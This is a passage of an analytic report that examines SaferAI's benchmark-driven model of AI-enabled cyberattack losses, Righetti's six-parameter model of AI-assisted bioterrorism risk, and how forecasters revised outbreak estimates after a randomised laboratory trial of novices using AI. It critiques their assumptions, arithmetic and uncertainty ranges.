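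They disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities. Some expected AI to lead to many more attacks, because the technical work takes up most of an attacker's time. Others thought skill was not the main obstacle, since a new group also needs money and a reputation, and more frequent attacks attract more police attention. They also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

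The specialists' ranges were also uneven. A specialist whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to be less sure and to give a wider range. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged 0.38, and for one specialist it was only 0.08. Another gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline for the same input, apparently without considering the baseline.

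For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five kinds of cybersecurity professional, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. To test the method, SaferAI also had these simulated experts estimate the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower.

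The ransomware model multiplies the number of groups by the attacks per group and the damage per attack. If two of these are 70% too low, the product is about an eleventh of what it should be. SaferAI compared the two sets of experts' estimates of total uplift, the increase in risk that AI causes, and some differed by more than a factor of ten.

Nobody knows which set is closer to the truth, though SaferAI thinks the simulated results may be too low. One of the five professional profiles in its prompts called for conservative estimates of attackers' abilities, which may be part of the reason. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower uplift for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt said it could solve all the easier ones too. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the experts even though that model's own Cybench score defined the current setting, so the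 model was estimating how much an AI like itself would help criminals.

### When AI lowers the estimate

In Murray and colleagues' model, expected losses at the current setting were higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for fraud by amateurs. They were lower for ransomware attacks on large companies and for espionage by leading states.

One explanation is that the simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 would hinder highly skilled attackers and might mislead them. The model multiplies its inputs, so small reductions compound. If each of the four main inputs falls by 10%, expected losses fall by about a third.

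The other reason, which is unrelated to AI's usefulness, is that many baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ones, even though their prompts included the baseline range. In an invented example, the baseline has a minimum of 5, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 50, which gives a mean of 15.8. If a simulated expert answers 6, 11 and 20 for attackers with AI, the most likely value rises by 10%, but the mean falls by 26%, to 11.7.

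The mean falls here because a language model gave narrower ranges than the people who set the baseline, whereas in the earlier example of a survey of attackers it fell because forecasters had learned something. SaferAI could reduce this problem by using the simulated experts to estimate the baseline too, so that both sets of ranges had the same biases.

### Which input matters

SaferAI ranked the inputs in two ways. Shapley attribution shows which inputs account for the change in expected losses when attackers get AI. The analyst switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline means to their means with AI, records how much the logarithm of the loss changes at each switch, and averages over every possible order. In a model that only multiplies, the order makes no difference, and each input's contribution is simply

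log(mean with AI / mean without AI)

Suppose AI multiplies the number of groups by 1.5, attacks per group by 1.1, the chance of success by 2 and damage by 1.2. Losses then rise about fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, the chance of success accounts for 50% of the rise, the number of groups for 29%, damage for 13% and attacks per group for 7%.

The Borgonovo delta index measures how much the uncertainty at one setting depends on each input. It shows how far the whole distribution of losses would shift, on average, if somebody learned an input's true value:

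δ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | X)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the distribution of losses before the input X is known, and f(y | X) is the distribution afterwards. The index is 0 if learning X never changes the distribution, and approaches 1 if X determines losses almost completely. For example, if losses are equally likely to be high or low, and learning X always makes one of these 90% likely, the index is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. Unlike the Sobol index, it is the same whether it is calculated from losses or from their logarithms.

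The input that contributed most to uplift varied between scenarios, although it was never the number of attacks per group. All four inputs contributed similarly to the uncertainty, and knowing any one of them would leave much of it unexplained. SaferAI's results therefore offer no single obvious target for research, unlike the decision to keep the 737 MAX flying, which depended on one assumption about pilots.

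That finding is only as reliable as the simulated experts' ranges. Murray and colleagues report that these experts expressed uncertainty less consistently than the humans did, so the even split may partly reflect how a language model fills in ranges.

The human experts' distributions had heavier tails at higher levels of AI capability, which is reasonable, since the highest test levels described AI that did not yet exist. Very high values also pulled the mean of their distribution above its 75th percentile. The simulated experts' distributions showed no trend toward heavier tails. In their version of the ransomware scenario, the 90% interval for yearly losses runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion at the current setting and from $30 million to $2.9 billion at the top setting. The interval narrows in relative terms, with the upper bound falling from about 190 times the lower bound to about 97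 times.

### The scores of 2026

The Cybench input was soon out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 Cybench tasks it was given, in each of ten trials. The company no longer considered the benchmark informative enough about the most capable models. According to AI World, Anthropic had already called Cybench saturated in its report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

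Anthropic also found grading errors that had marked correct solutions as wrong, and corrected some of its earlier scores. If the same errors affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, the 55% that SaferAI used was too low from the start.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 tasks with three attempts at each, according to *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model. The table shows the results of applying SaferAI's method to all three scores. SaferAI has estimates for ten Cybench tasks, of which level 10 is the hardest.

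| AI model | Tasks solved | Level if untested tasks count as failures | Level if untested tasks count at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (SaferAI's current setting) | 20 of 37 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 of 33 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 of 35 | 9 | 10 |

On Cybench, Mythos Preview is at or just below the risk model's top setting. Under SaferAI's cautious rule, it falls below that setting only because Anthropic did not run every task. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may also reflect different tasks and test conditions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions the sceptics' argument that the two perform about equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

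Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* results database still listed ten agents in July 2026, the same number the original paper tested. Murray and colleagues had warned in 2025 that the public results left out newer AI models and that their current setting was probably too low.

The missing BountyBench score matters far more than the Cybench one. The next table compares the simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware scenario at the current and top settings.

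| Input | Benchmark | Current setting | Top setting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | BountyBench | 12 | 18 | 1.48 |
| Attacks per group | BountyBench | 215 | 250 | 1.16 |
| Three attack steps, multiplied | BountyBench | 31% | 38% | 1.23 |
| Two attack steps, multiplied | Cybench | 58% | 60% | 1.03 |
| Chance that the victim pays | Cybench | 34% | 30% | 0.88 |
| Size of ransom | Cybench | $627,000 | $625,000 | 1.00 |
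| Cost of recovery | Cybench | $703,000 | $761,000 | 1.08 |

Moving only the Cybench inputs to the top setting would raise losses by about 7%, while moving only the BountyBench inputs would roughly double them. These figures are approximate because multiplying the most likely values of the inputs does not give the exact most likely value of the result. The human experts' estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench. The Cybench score has changed the most since 2025, but it hardly affects the forecast. The database has no published update for the BountyBench score, which could double the forecast losses.

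SaferAI last ran its simulations in October 2025, so its published "current" figures describe the AI of that time. With both benchmarks at the top setting, the simulated experts' estimate of the most likely loss rises from $103 million to $196 million a year.

### What a perfect score leaves out

In an online exchange with SaferAI, one critic doubted that benchmark scores were very informative about the potential impact of Mythos Preview. He thought specialists who knew what an AI model could do should estimate the total damage directly, because the loss model would otherwise miss large effects, such as criminals rushing into a profitable kind of attack or companies improving their defences once losses grew.

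SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably its main limitation. Some of its specialists had complained that a test task had little to do with the attack step they were judging. SaferAI said it was adding other evidence, including tests on simulated computer networks, transcripts of AI models at work and records of real incidents.

SaferAI was less willing to give up the detailed questions. Its specialists found narrow questions easier to answer, and a few older studies had found that they give better estimates. Experts answering one broad question might also have different attacks in mind. But SaferAI conceded that multiplying the answers might undo the benefit of narrow questions, and hoped to try both methods. The critic replied that easy agreement on narrow questions could hide disagreement about the total. Trying both methods on the same scenario would be the best test,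 since comparing the results could expose mistakes in either.

The critic was right about the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had also solved nearly all of Cybench, although AI World notes that it had up to 30 attempts per task. The two models still scored differently on CyberGym, a larger benchmark that SaferAI had considered but not chosen. Anthropic reports 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6.

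Mythos Preview's results on simulated networks were more mixed. It was the first AI model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But the network had no active defences, and the model failed in a separate simulation that involved industrial control equipment. Two of SaferAI's nine scenarios are attacks on electricity companies' control systems. A perfect Cybench score would raise the Cybench setting for those scenarios just as it does for ransomware, even though the model failed in the industrial control simulation.

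Newer tests may not fit into the network. SaferAI wanted benchmarks on which a given score always means the same thing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports results on CyScenarioBench but notes that each developer's score comes from a different set of tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) takes a more promising approach by placing tasks from several benchmarks on one difficulty scale. A network could use an AI model's position on that scale as its root node.

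Updating the network is easy only until an AI model passes the hardest task that SaferAI's experts considered, which is the current top setting. SaferAI would need new estimates for anything harder. Its human study of one scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

SaferAI assumes that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI, but Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, so even an accurate test level would not give the risk from it. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the chance of access as another input, but left it out because determined attackers could get around the safeguards of the time. Including it could change the estimate considerably. For example, if AI increases the losses from each group that uses it tenfold, but only one group in ten obtains it, total losses rise to 1.9 times their previous level.

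SaferAI has not yet compared its results with real losses. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that numerical forecasts make this comparison possible, because if a predicted tenfold rise in damage did not happen, that would prompt a review. But for ransomware, the upper end of the current 90% interval is about 200 times the lower end, so actual losses would have to be very far from the forecast to contradict it.

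## A six-parameter model of AI-assisted bioterrorism

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, estimates how likely a lone attacker is to start an epidemic in a given year and how much AI could raise that chance. SaferAI needed hundreds of estimates to convert test scores into dollars, but this model has only six parameters, so a reader can recalculate it by hand.

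A lone attacker here means up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic means an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti leaves out states, larger groups and diseases that don't spread between people, so he regards his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

He puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year without help from advanced AI, with a 90% interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. If an AI system passes two hypothetical tests, the chance rises to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The first test is a three-month randomised trial in which the system must enable a further 10% of science graduates to complete the laboratory work. Researchers have since run a trial of this general kind. In the second test, the system must help graduates write an attack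 plan that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory.

### The parameters and their evidence

Righetti multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

The first four parameters differ between three groups of people, so he does the calculation separately for each group and adds the results. The table shows the central values from his chapter on the parameters.

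| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money to attempt it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share who could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| O: share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles and avoid arrest | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
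| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

A is the parameter with the best evidence. To estimate it for PhDs, Righetti starts with about 2,600 relevant US doctorates a year, counts 16 years' worth of graduates as having current skills, assumes that 60% of them could afford the equipment, and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. That gives about 87,000 people. He raises the estimate to 150,000 after checking it against private sources.

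In estimating L, Righetti knew of no public experiment on how often novices succeed, and the specialists he interviewed disagreed strongly. One published panel had given highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance of success and novices at most 5%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The median answers implied a chance of about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates. As a rough check, Righetti also used error rates from surgery, gliding and other skilled work.

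L also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates, from bomb plots, other attack preparations and the survey, that half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. By that estimate, 32% of those who put in a month last three months and 8% last a year. He compared this dropout rate with data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

In the AI scenario, Righetti adds the trial's full 10 percentage points to the success rate of all science graduates, which may be too much. The trial would pay its participants for success, which gives them a reason to continue. If only 32% of attackers last three months, and AI helps those attackers as much as it helps the participants, the average gain is closer to 3 points. Attackers who last more than three months might gain more.

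The comparisons for O are even looser. Two of 32 known plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured or killed the target, and 18 of 23 major heists succeeded. Terrorists obtained a biological agent in 26 of 130 recorded attempts. Righetti then raised the rate because anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably unusually capable.

Righetti bases E mainly on private conversations with experts and withholds most of the detail for security reasons. He multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads to get 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He bases D on the death tolls of natural epidemics. Most of the averages he compares are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. These averages depend heavily on a small chance of more than 100 million deaths.

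### How many people would try

R is the hardest parameter to estimate, and Righetti expects research to narrow it less than the others. Past attempts to obtain such weapons suggest about 0.01 per million science graduates a year. He also assumes attempts to cause an epidemic are about as common as plots to assassinate a US president, which he puts at 0.1 per million. He treats the highest survey answer for science graduates, 100 per million, as an upper bound.

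The assassination figure appears to be a mistake. The chapter gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, but the appendix gives one plot per 400 million. The appendix is right, since 175 million adults over almost 80 years make about 14 billion person-years, or roughly 430 million for each of the 32 plots. The chapter's rate is therefore about 30 times too high. Righetti doesn't say exactly how he combined his comparisons, but his central value of 0.03 is the midpoint of 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. With the corrected rate, the midpoint would be 0.005.

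The appendix and the chapter also give different estimates of the chance that a given person seriously tries in a given year. The appendix puts it at 1 in a billion, with a range from 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 50 million. The chapter's model uses 1 in 33 million for science graduates, which is 30 times higher and outside that range. One reason to prefer a higher figure is that public records miss many foiled or abandoned plots. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people in the US who intend to use the poison ricin is more than 30 times the public count. But he doesn't explain why the two estimates differ.

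### From 0.15% to 1%

For the AI scenario, Righetti raises L to 40% for PhDs, 11% for science graduates and 1% for everyone else. He also doubles R for the last two groups, because more people might try if they expected to succeed. He leaves O unchanged. AI would help with planning, but the many new people who could do the laboratory work would be less capable on average, and he assumes that these two effects roughly cancel out.

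| Group | Capable people now | Attacks a year now | Capable people with AI | Attacks a year with AI | Increase in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 19,500 | 0.0059 | 39,000 | 0.0117 | 2 times |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 0.0016 | 572,000 | 0.0343 | 22 times |
| Everyone else | 26,000 | 0.0003 | 520,000 | 0.0104 | 40 times |
| Total | 97,500 | 0.0077 | 1,131,000 | 0.0564 | 7.4 times |

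Multiplying the totals by E (20%) gives a 0.15% chance of an epidemic now and 1.13% with AI. Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.05%, with 89,000 and 981,000 capable people. His results are medians from 100,000 Monte Carlo runs, and the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of central values.

The printed values for O also vary. For people without a PhD, his text gives 50%, his summary table 33% and his results tables 26%. The tables label O as the share of people whom someone would stop, but in the parameter chapter it is the share who get through. Using 50% would raise the chance of an epidemic with AI from 1.13% to nearly 2%.

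The death figures differ more. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. For the AI scenario, the product is about 26,000, but he reports 14,000. This is probably because 2.5 million is a mean, while the reported results are medians. A lognormal distribution with his range for D, 100,000 to 10 million, has a mean of about 2.7 million and a median of 1 million. "Expected deaths" normally refers to the mean, so his figures are too low for that label.

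### Which parameters matter most

Righetti tested the effect of raising two parameters, L and R, for science graduates. The median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year when he raised only L, from 1% to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only R, to 1 per million. When he raised both, the median exceeded 100,000. He attributes the width of his baseline intervals mainly to R among PhDs and to the chance of a very severe epidemic.

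He doesn't rank all six parameters, but his 90% intervals are enough to rank them. The next table shows each parameter's share of the total uncertainty about deaths, calculated from the squared half-width of its interval on a logarithmic scale.

| Parameter | 90% interval for PhDs | Share for PhDs | 90% interval for science graduates | Share for science graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: would try, per million a year | 0.03 to 3 | 38% | 0.003 to 0.3 | 33% |
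| D: deaths | 0.1 to 10 million | 38% | 0.1 to 10 million | 33% |
| L: laboratory success | 5% to 50% | 10% | 0.1% to 4% | 21% |
| A: people | 40,000 to 400,000 | 10% | 10 to 40 million | 3% |
| O: practical success | 40% to 100% | 2% | 10% to 70% | 6% |
| E: becomes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 3% | 10% to 40% | 3% |

R and D matter equally for deaths, but R matters most for the chance of an epidemic because D has no effect on it. Much of D's range also reflects real differences between epidemics, which research cannot remove.

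E ranks low only because Righetti gave it a narrow range, a factor of two either way. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, answers on whether a suitable virus is already known fell into two clusters. Righetti gave those answers little weight, partly because some respondents had misunderstood the question. Even so, the range implies a lot of confidence about something on which experts disagree so sharply.

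The interval for the overall result is probably also too narrow. It extends a factor of about 8 in either direction, while the interval for R alone extends a factor of 10. That can happen if the simulation draws R separately for each group, because high and low values then partly offset each other. But unrecorded plots, or copycat attacks after a widely reported event, would affect all three groups at once. The total in the reactor study had the same weakness.

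### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and entered their own values. Their median estimates rose from 0.1% a year (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) in the AI scenario. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates. Their combined interval also understates their disagreement, because its ends are the medians of the individual lower and upper bounds, so it reflects how unsure a typical reviewer was. Some reviewers' intervals for the same parameter did not overlap.

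Taken separately, the specialists expected a smaller effect from AI. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose only threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6%, and their estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another thought its effect could be stronger than others believed.

GovAI's web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives 0.1% and 0.6% as the author's own conclusion, so people who read only that page see a lower forecast than the one in the full text.

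### Why the increase can be better known than the risk

In a model with only one group, the chance of an epidemic with AI divided by the chance without it would be:

(A × L₂ × O × R₂ × E) / (A × L₁ × O × R₁ × E) = (L₂ / L₁) × (R₂ / R₁)

The subscripts 1 and 2 are the values without and with AI. A, O and E are the same in both scenarios, so they cancel, and a forecaster can calculate the ratio without them. D cancels from the ratio of mean deaths in the same way.

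With three groups, the overall ratio is an average of the group ratios, weighted by each group's share of attacks today. PhDs account for 76% of those attacks, science graduates for 20% and everyone else for 3%, which gives the ratio of 7.4. E still cancels, but errors in A, O and R cancel only if they affect every group by the same factor. The table shows what happens when the errors differ between groups, and when AI has a different effect on willingness to try.

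| Assumption | Chance a year now | Chance a year with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 0.15% | 1.13% | 7.4 |
| E is 40% instead of 20% | 0.31% | 2.3% | 7.4 |
| R is 30 times lower for all groups | 0.005% | 0.04% | 7.4 |
| R is 30 times lower for all except PhDs | 0.12% | 0.26% | 2.2 |
| R is 10 times lower for PhDs only | 0.05% | 0.92% | 19 |
| R is 10 times higher for PhDs only | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.7 |
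| AI does not change R | 0.15% | 0.68% | 4.4 |
| AI raises R tenfold, instead of twofold, for all except PhDs | 0.15% | 4.7% | 31 |

If the assassination figure inflated R equally for every group, correcting it would lower both forecasts and leave their ratio unchanged. But if the appendix's rate of 1 in a billion is right for everyone except PhDs, AI would only about double the risk.

Even when R is wrong only for PhDs, the ratio is less uncertain than the baseline. Varying R for PhDs across its full interval changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7 in either direction and the baseline by a factor of 5.

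L does not cancel either, because Righetti adds 10 percentage points to L instead of multiplying it. AI makes science graduates 101 times as likely to succeed if 0.1% of them can do the work today, but only 3.5 times as likely if 4% can. The overall ratio changes less, from 8.6 to 5.3, because the other groups also contribute to it.

A bigger problem for the claim of a sevenfold rise is that Righetti's doubling of R is a guess, and AI might change R by more or less than that. One reviewer refused to raise R at all, calling an increase too speculative, while another expected the biggest jump among science graduates.

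Righetti also considers AI that helps discover dangerous viruses. In this case he raises E to 30% and D to 10 million, so neither cancels. The chance of an epidemic rises to 1.3% a year, and expected deaths rise to 52,000.

### The $100 billion comparison

Because the number of extra deaths is a difference rather than a ratio, none of the uncertainty about E or D cancels. Righetti values 12,000 extra deaths a year at $8.75 million each, or about $100 billion in total. He concludes that the AI scenario meets the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

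| Assumption | Extra deaths a year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's figures | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| Reviewers' median deaths | 6,000 | $53 billion |
| $3 million per life, which Righetti's appendix marks as preferred | 12,000 | $36 billion |
| Mean epidemic size of 2.5 million deaths | 22,500 | $197 billion |

The result could therefore fall above or below $100 billion even if the evidence about AI did not change. Righetti's interval runs from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

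The definition, as he quotes it, also fits this calculation poorly. It refers to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". His $100 billion is the value placed on lives, and by his figures the economic damage would add only about $7 billion. Every epidemic in the model kills more than 10,000 people and so meets the first criterion, with or without AI. The quoted definition specifies how bad an outcome must be, but not how likely. The comparison shows that the expected harm could be large enough to justify safeguards, but it cannot show that an AI system has crossed a $100 billion threshold.

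### Whether to put numbers on terrorism

Specialists have long disagreed about whether to calculate the risk of terrorism at all. Righetti cites critiques such as Brown and Cox's *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis*. Attacks are rare, so forecasters have little data, and experts using similar models have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. Motives also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

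A forecast of a rare attack is also hard to check. In a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, an estimate that neither an attack nor the absence of one could have refuted. Righetti's forecast has the same problem. Biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019 and caused no epidemic. Fifty years without an epidemic rule out only rates above about 6% a year, by the rule of three. Even if the rate were 1% a year, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no epidemic in fifty years.

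Righetti accepts that analysis cannot remove this uncertainty. He replies that companies and governments have to decide on safeguards anyway, and that writing down numbers helps them see where experts disagree. He follows the critics' advice to keep the model simple, discuss the arguments as well as the numbers, and include specialists with opposing views. He also published an interactive version where readers can enter their own values.

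His reply doesn't solve the problem of checking the forecast against events. But as with the reactor study, writing down the inputs lets readers find weak points, such as the thirtyfold difference between Righetti's two estimates of R.

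## Forecasts of biological risk before and after a laboratory trial

Righetti had no public experimental data on how many science graduates could make a virus. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, ran an experiment to measure this with his help. Forecasters recorded their expectations beforehand and reconsidered the risk of an epidemic after seeing the result, so this case shows how much a forecast changes when a measurement replaces a guess.

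Williams and colleagues, whose survey Righetti had used, asked experts and superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the question, each time supposing that AI had reached a particular test result by early 2026. The table shows some of the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

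| Supposition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

With safeguards, the experts' estimate for the influenza scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. The abstract puts the 0.4% beside the 1.5%, which makes it look as if safeguards would undo the effect of AI passing the test.

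### A condition met years early

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median respondent did not expect AI to match the best team of virologists until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to give the test to teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025.

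Should the forecast for 2028 then have risen to 1.5%? For a single forecaster with consistent beliefs, the figures have to satisfy

P(epidemic) = P(test passed) × 1.5% + P(test not passed) × P(epidemic if not passed)

If the left side is 0.3%, the forecaster can put the chance that AI passes the test in time at no more than 20%, because a higher chance would push the first term above 0.3%. With a 10% chance, the first term is 0.15% and the risk without a pass is 0.17%. A forecaster who learns that AI has passed the test, and learns nothing else, drops the second term and raises the forecast to 1.5%.

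The survey's figures are medians, which may come from different people and so need not satisfy this equation. A more serious difficulty is that forecasters also learned which AI model had passed and what else it could do. An expert who imagined AI matching the best virologists within a year may have pictured rapid progress on everything, including practical help for beginners. The experts' answers suggest this, because they gave a slightly higher risk if AI passed the written test than if half of non-experts could make influenza, even though a good test score does no harm by itself.

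Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has passed the test, and that the risk is 2% if it also helps beginners greatly in the laboratory and 0.3% if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks such help is 70% likely would estimate the risk at about 1.5%. If later evidence lowers the 70% to 10%, the estimate falls to about 0.5%, even though the test result hasn't changed.

Keeping the forecast at 0.3% would also need a justification. Most of the people behind that figure expected the result five years later than it came, and having underestimated the speed of AI progress by that much, they have reason to expect more from the AI of 2028. The early pass was therefore a reason to make a new forecast, probably above 0.3%, but it was not enough to determine what the new figure should be.

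The institute asked again some months after o3 had met the condition, when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although this question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. This shows that informed people were not treating 1.5% as the new forecast, but because the two panels differed, it doesn't show that anyone abandoned an earlier answer.

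### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on Active Site's trial, which tested the kind of practical help that the experts may have had in mind. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

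Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each came from.

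The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preliminary) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (additional) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

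Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between the groups shows how much room this leaves:

difference = 4/77 − 5/76 = −1.4 percentage points

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 3.8 points

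interval = −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8 = −8.8 to +6.1 points

This formula is rough when there are so few successes. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives a range of −10 to +7 points. With either method, the trial's results are consistent with a moderate benefit from AI, no benefit, or some harm.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85% chance that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This effect can't be calculated by cubing 1.42, because participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. Hong and colleagues did not register the pooled analysis in advance and turned to it because few people had finished, so it deserves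 less weight than the main comparison.

Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and participants with AI also had a higher completion rate than those without it on 21 of them. They finished cell culture about six days sooner. Because the steps follow one another, an early lead carries through to the later ones, so the 21 results are far from independent.

Part of the problem was that AI models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning, and beginners could not always tell. The way people used AI also contributed, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

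### What the forecasters expected, and what they changed

Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before anyone knew the trial's result, the forecasters predicted what share of each group in the trial would complete the core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
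| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. A success rate of 27% would have meant that about 21 people with AI succeeded, instead of 4. The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, 17 people are too few to say much about virologists in general.

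Hong and colleagues had made a similar mistake when they planned the trial. They chose the number of participants by assuming success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, although they had little evidence for these rates, which the trial was meant to measure. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

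Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's result and reconsidered the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts), the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Six lowered their estimates, eight left them unchanged and one raised theirs.

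After the trial, 26 estimates fell and 9 rose, which suggests that the trial pushed estimates down. Respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some may have moved towards the group rather than responded to the trial. But a general drift towards the median would have raised about as many estimates as it lowered, because about half started below it.

The trial result lowered the median forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%. That fall is small compared with the spread of forecasts in the first survey, where the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The medians also depend on how the question is posed. When forecasters were asked to suppose that only 5% of an AI group succeeded in a repeat of the trial, their median risk was 0.3%, higher than the 0.2% they gave after seeing almost exactly that result in 2025.

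The forecasters' answers to other questions suggest why the change was so small. Their median risk forecast was 0.7% if a 2026 repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if it found 50% success with AI. So a fivefold effect in the laboratory would only about double the forecast, and finding no effect could not lower it much. After learning the result, forecasters cut their estimates of beginners' ability to make a virus much more sharply than their estimates of an outbreak. That is reasonable, because the outbreak question also covers accidents and attacks by trained biologists, which don't depend on how well beginners grow cells.

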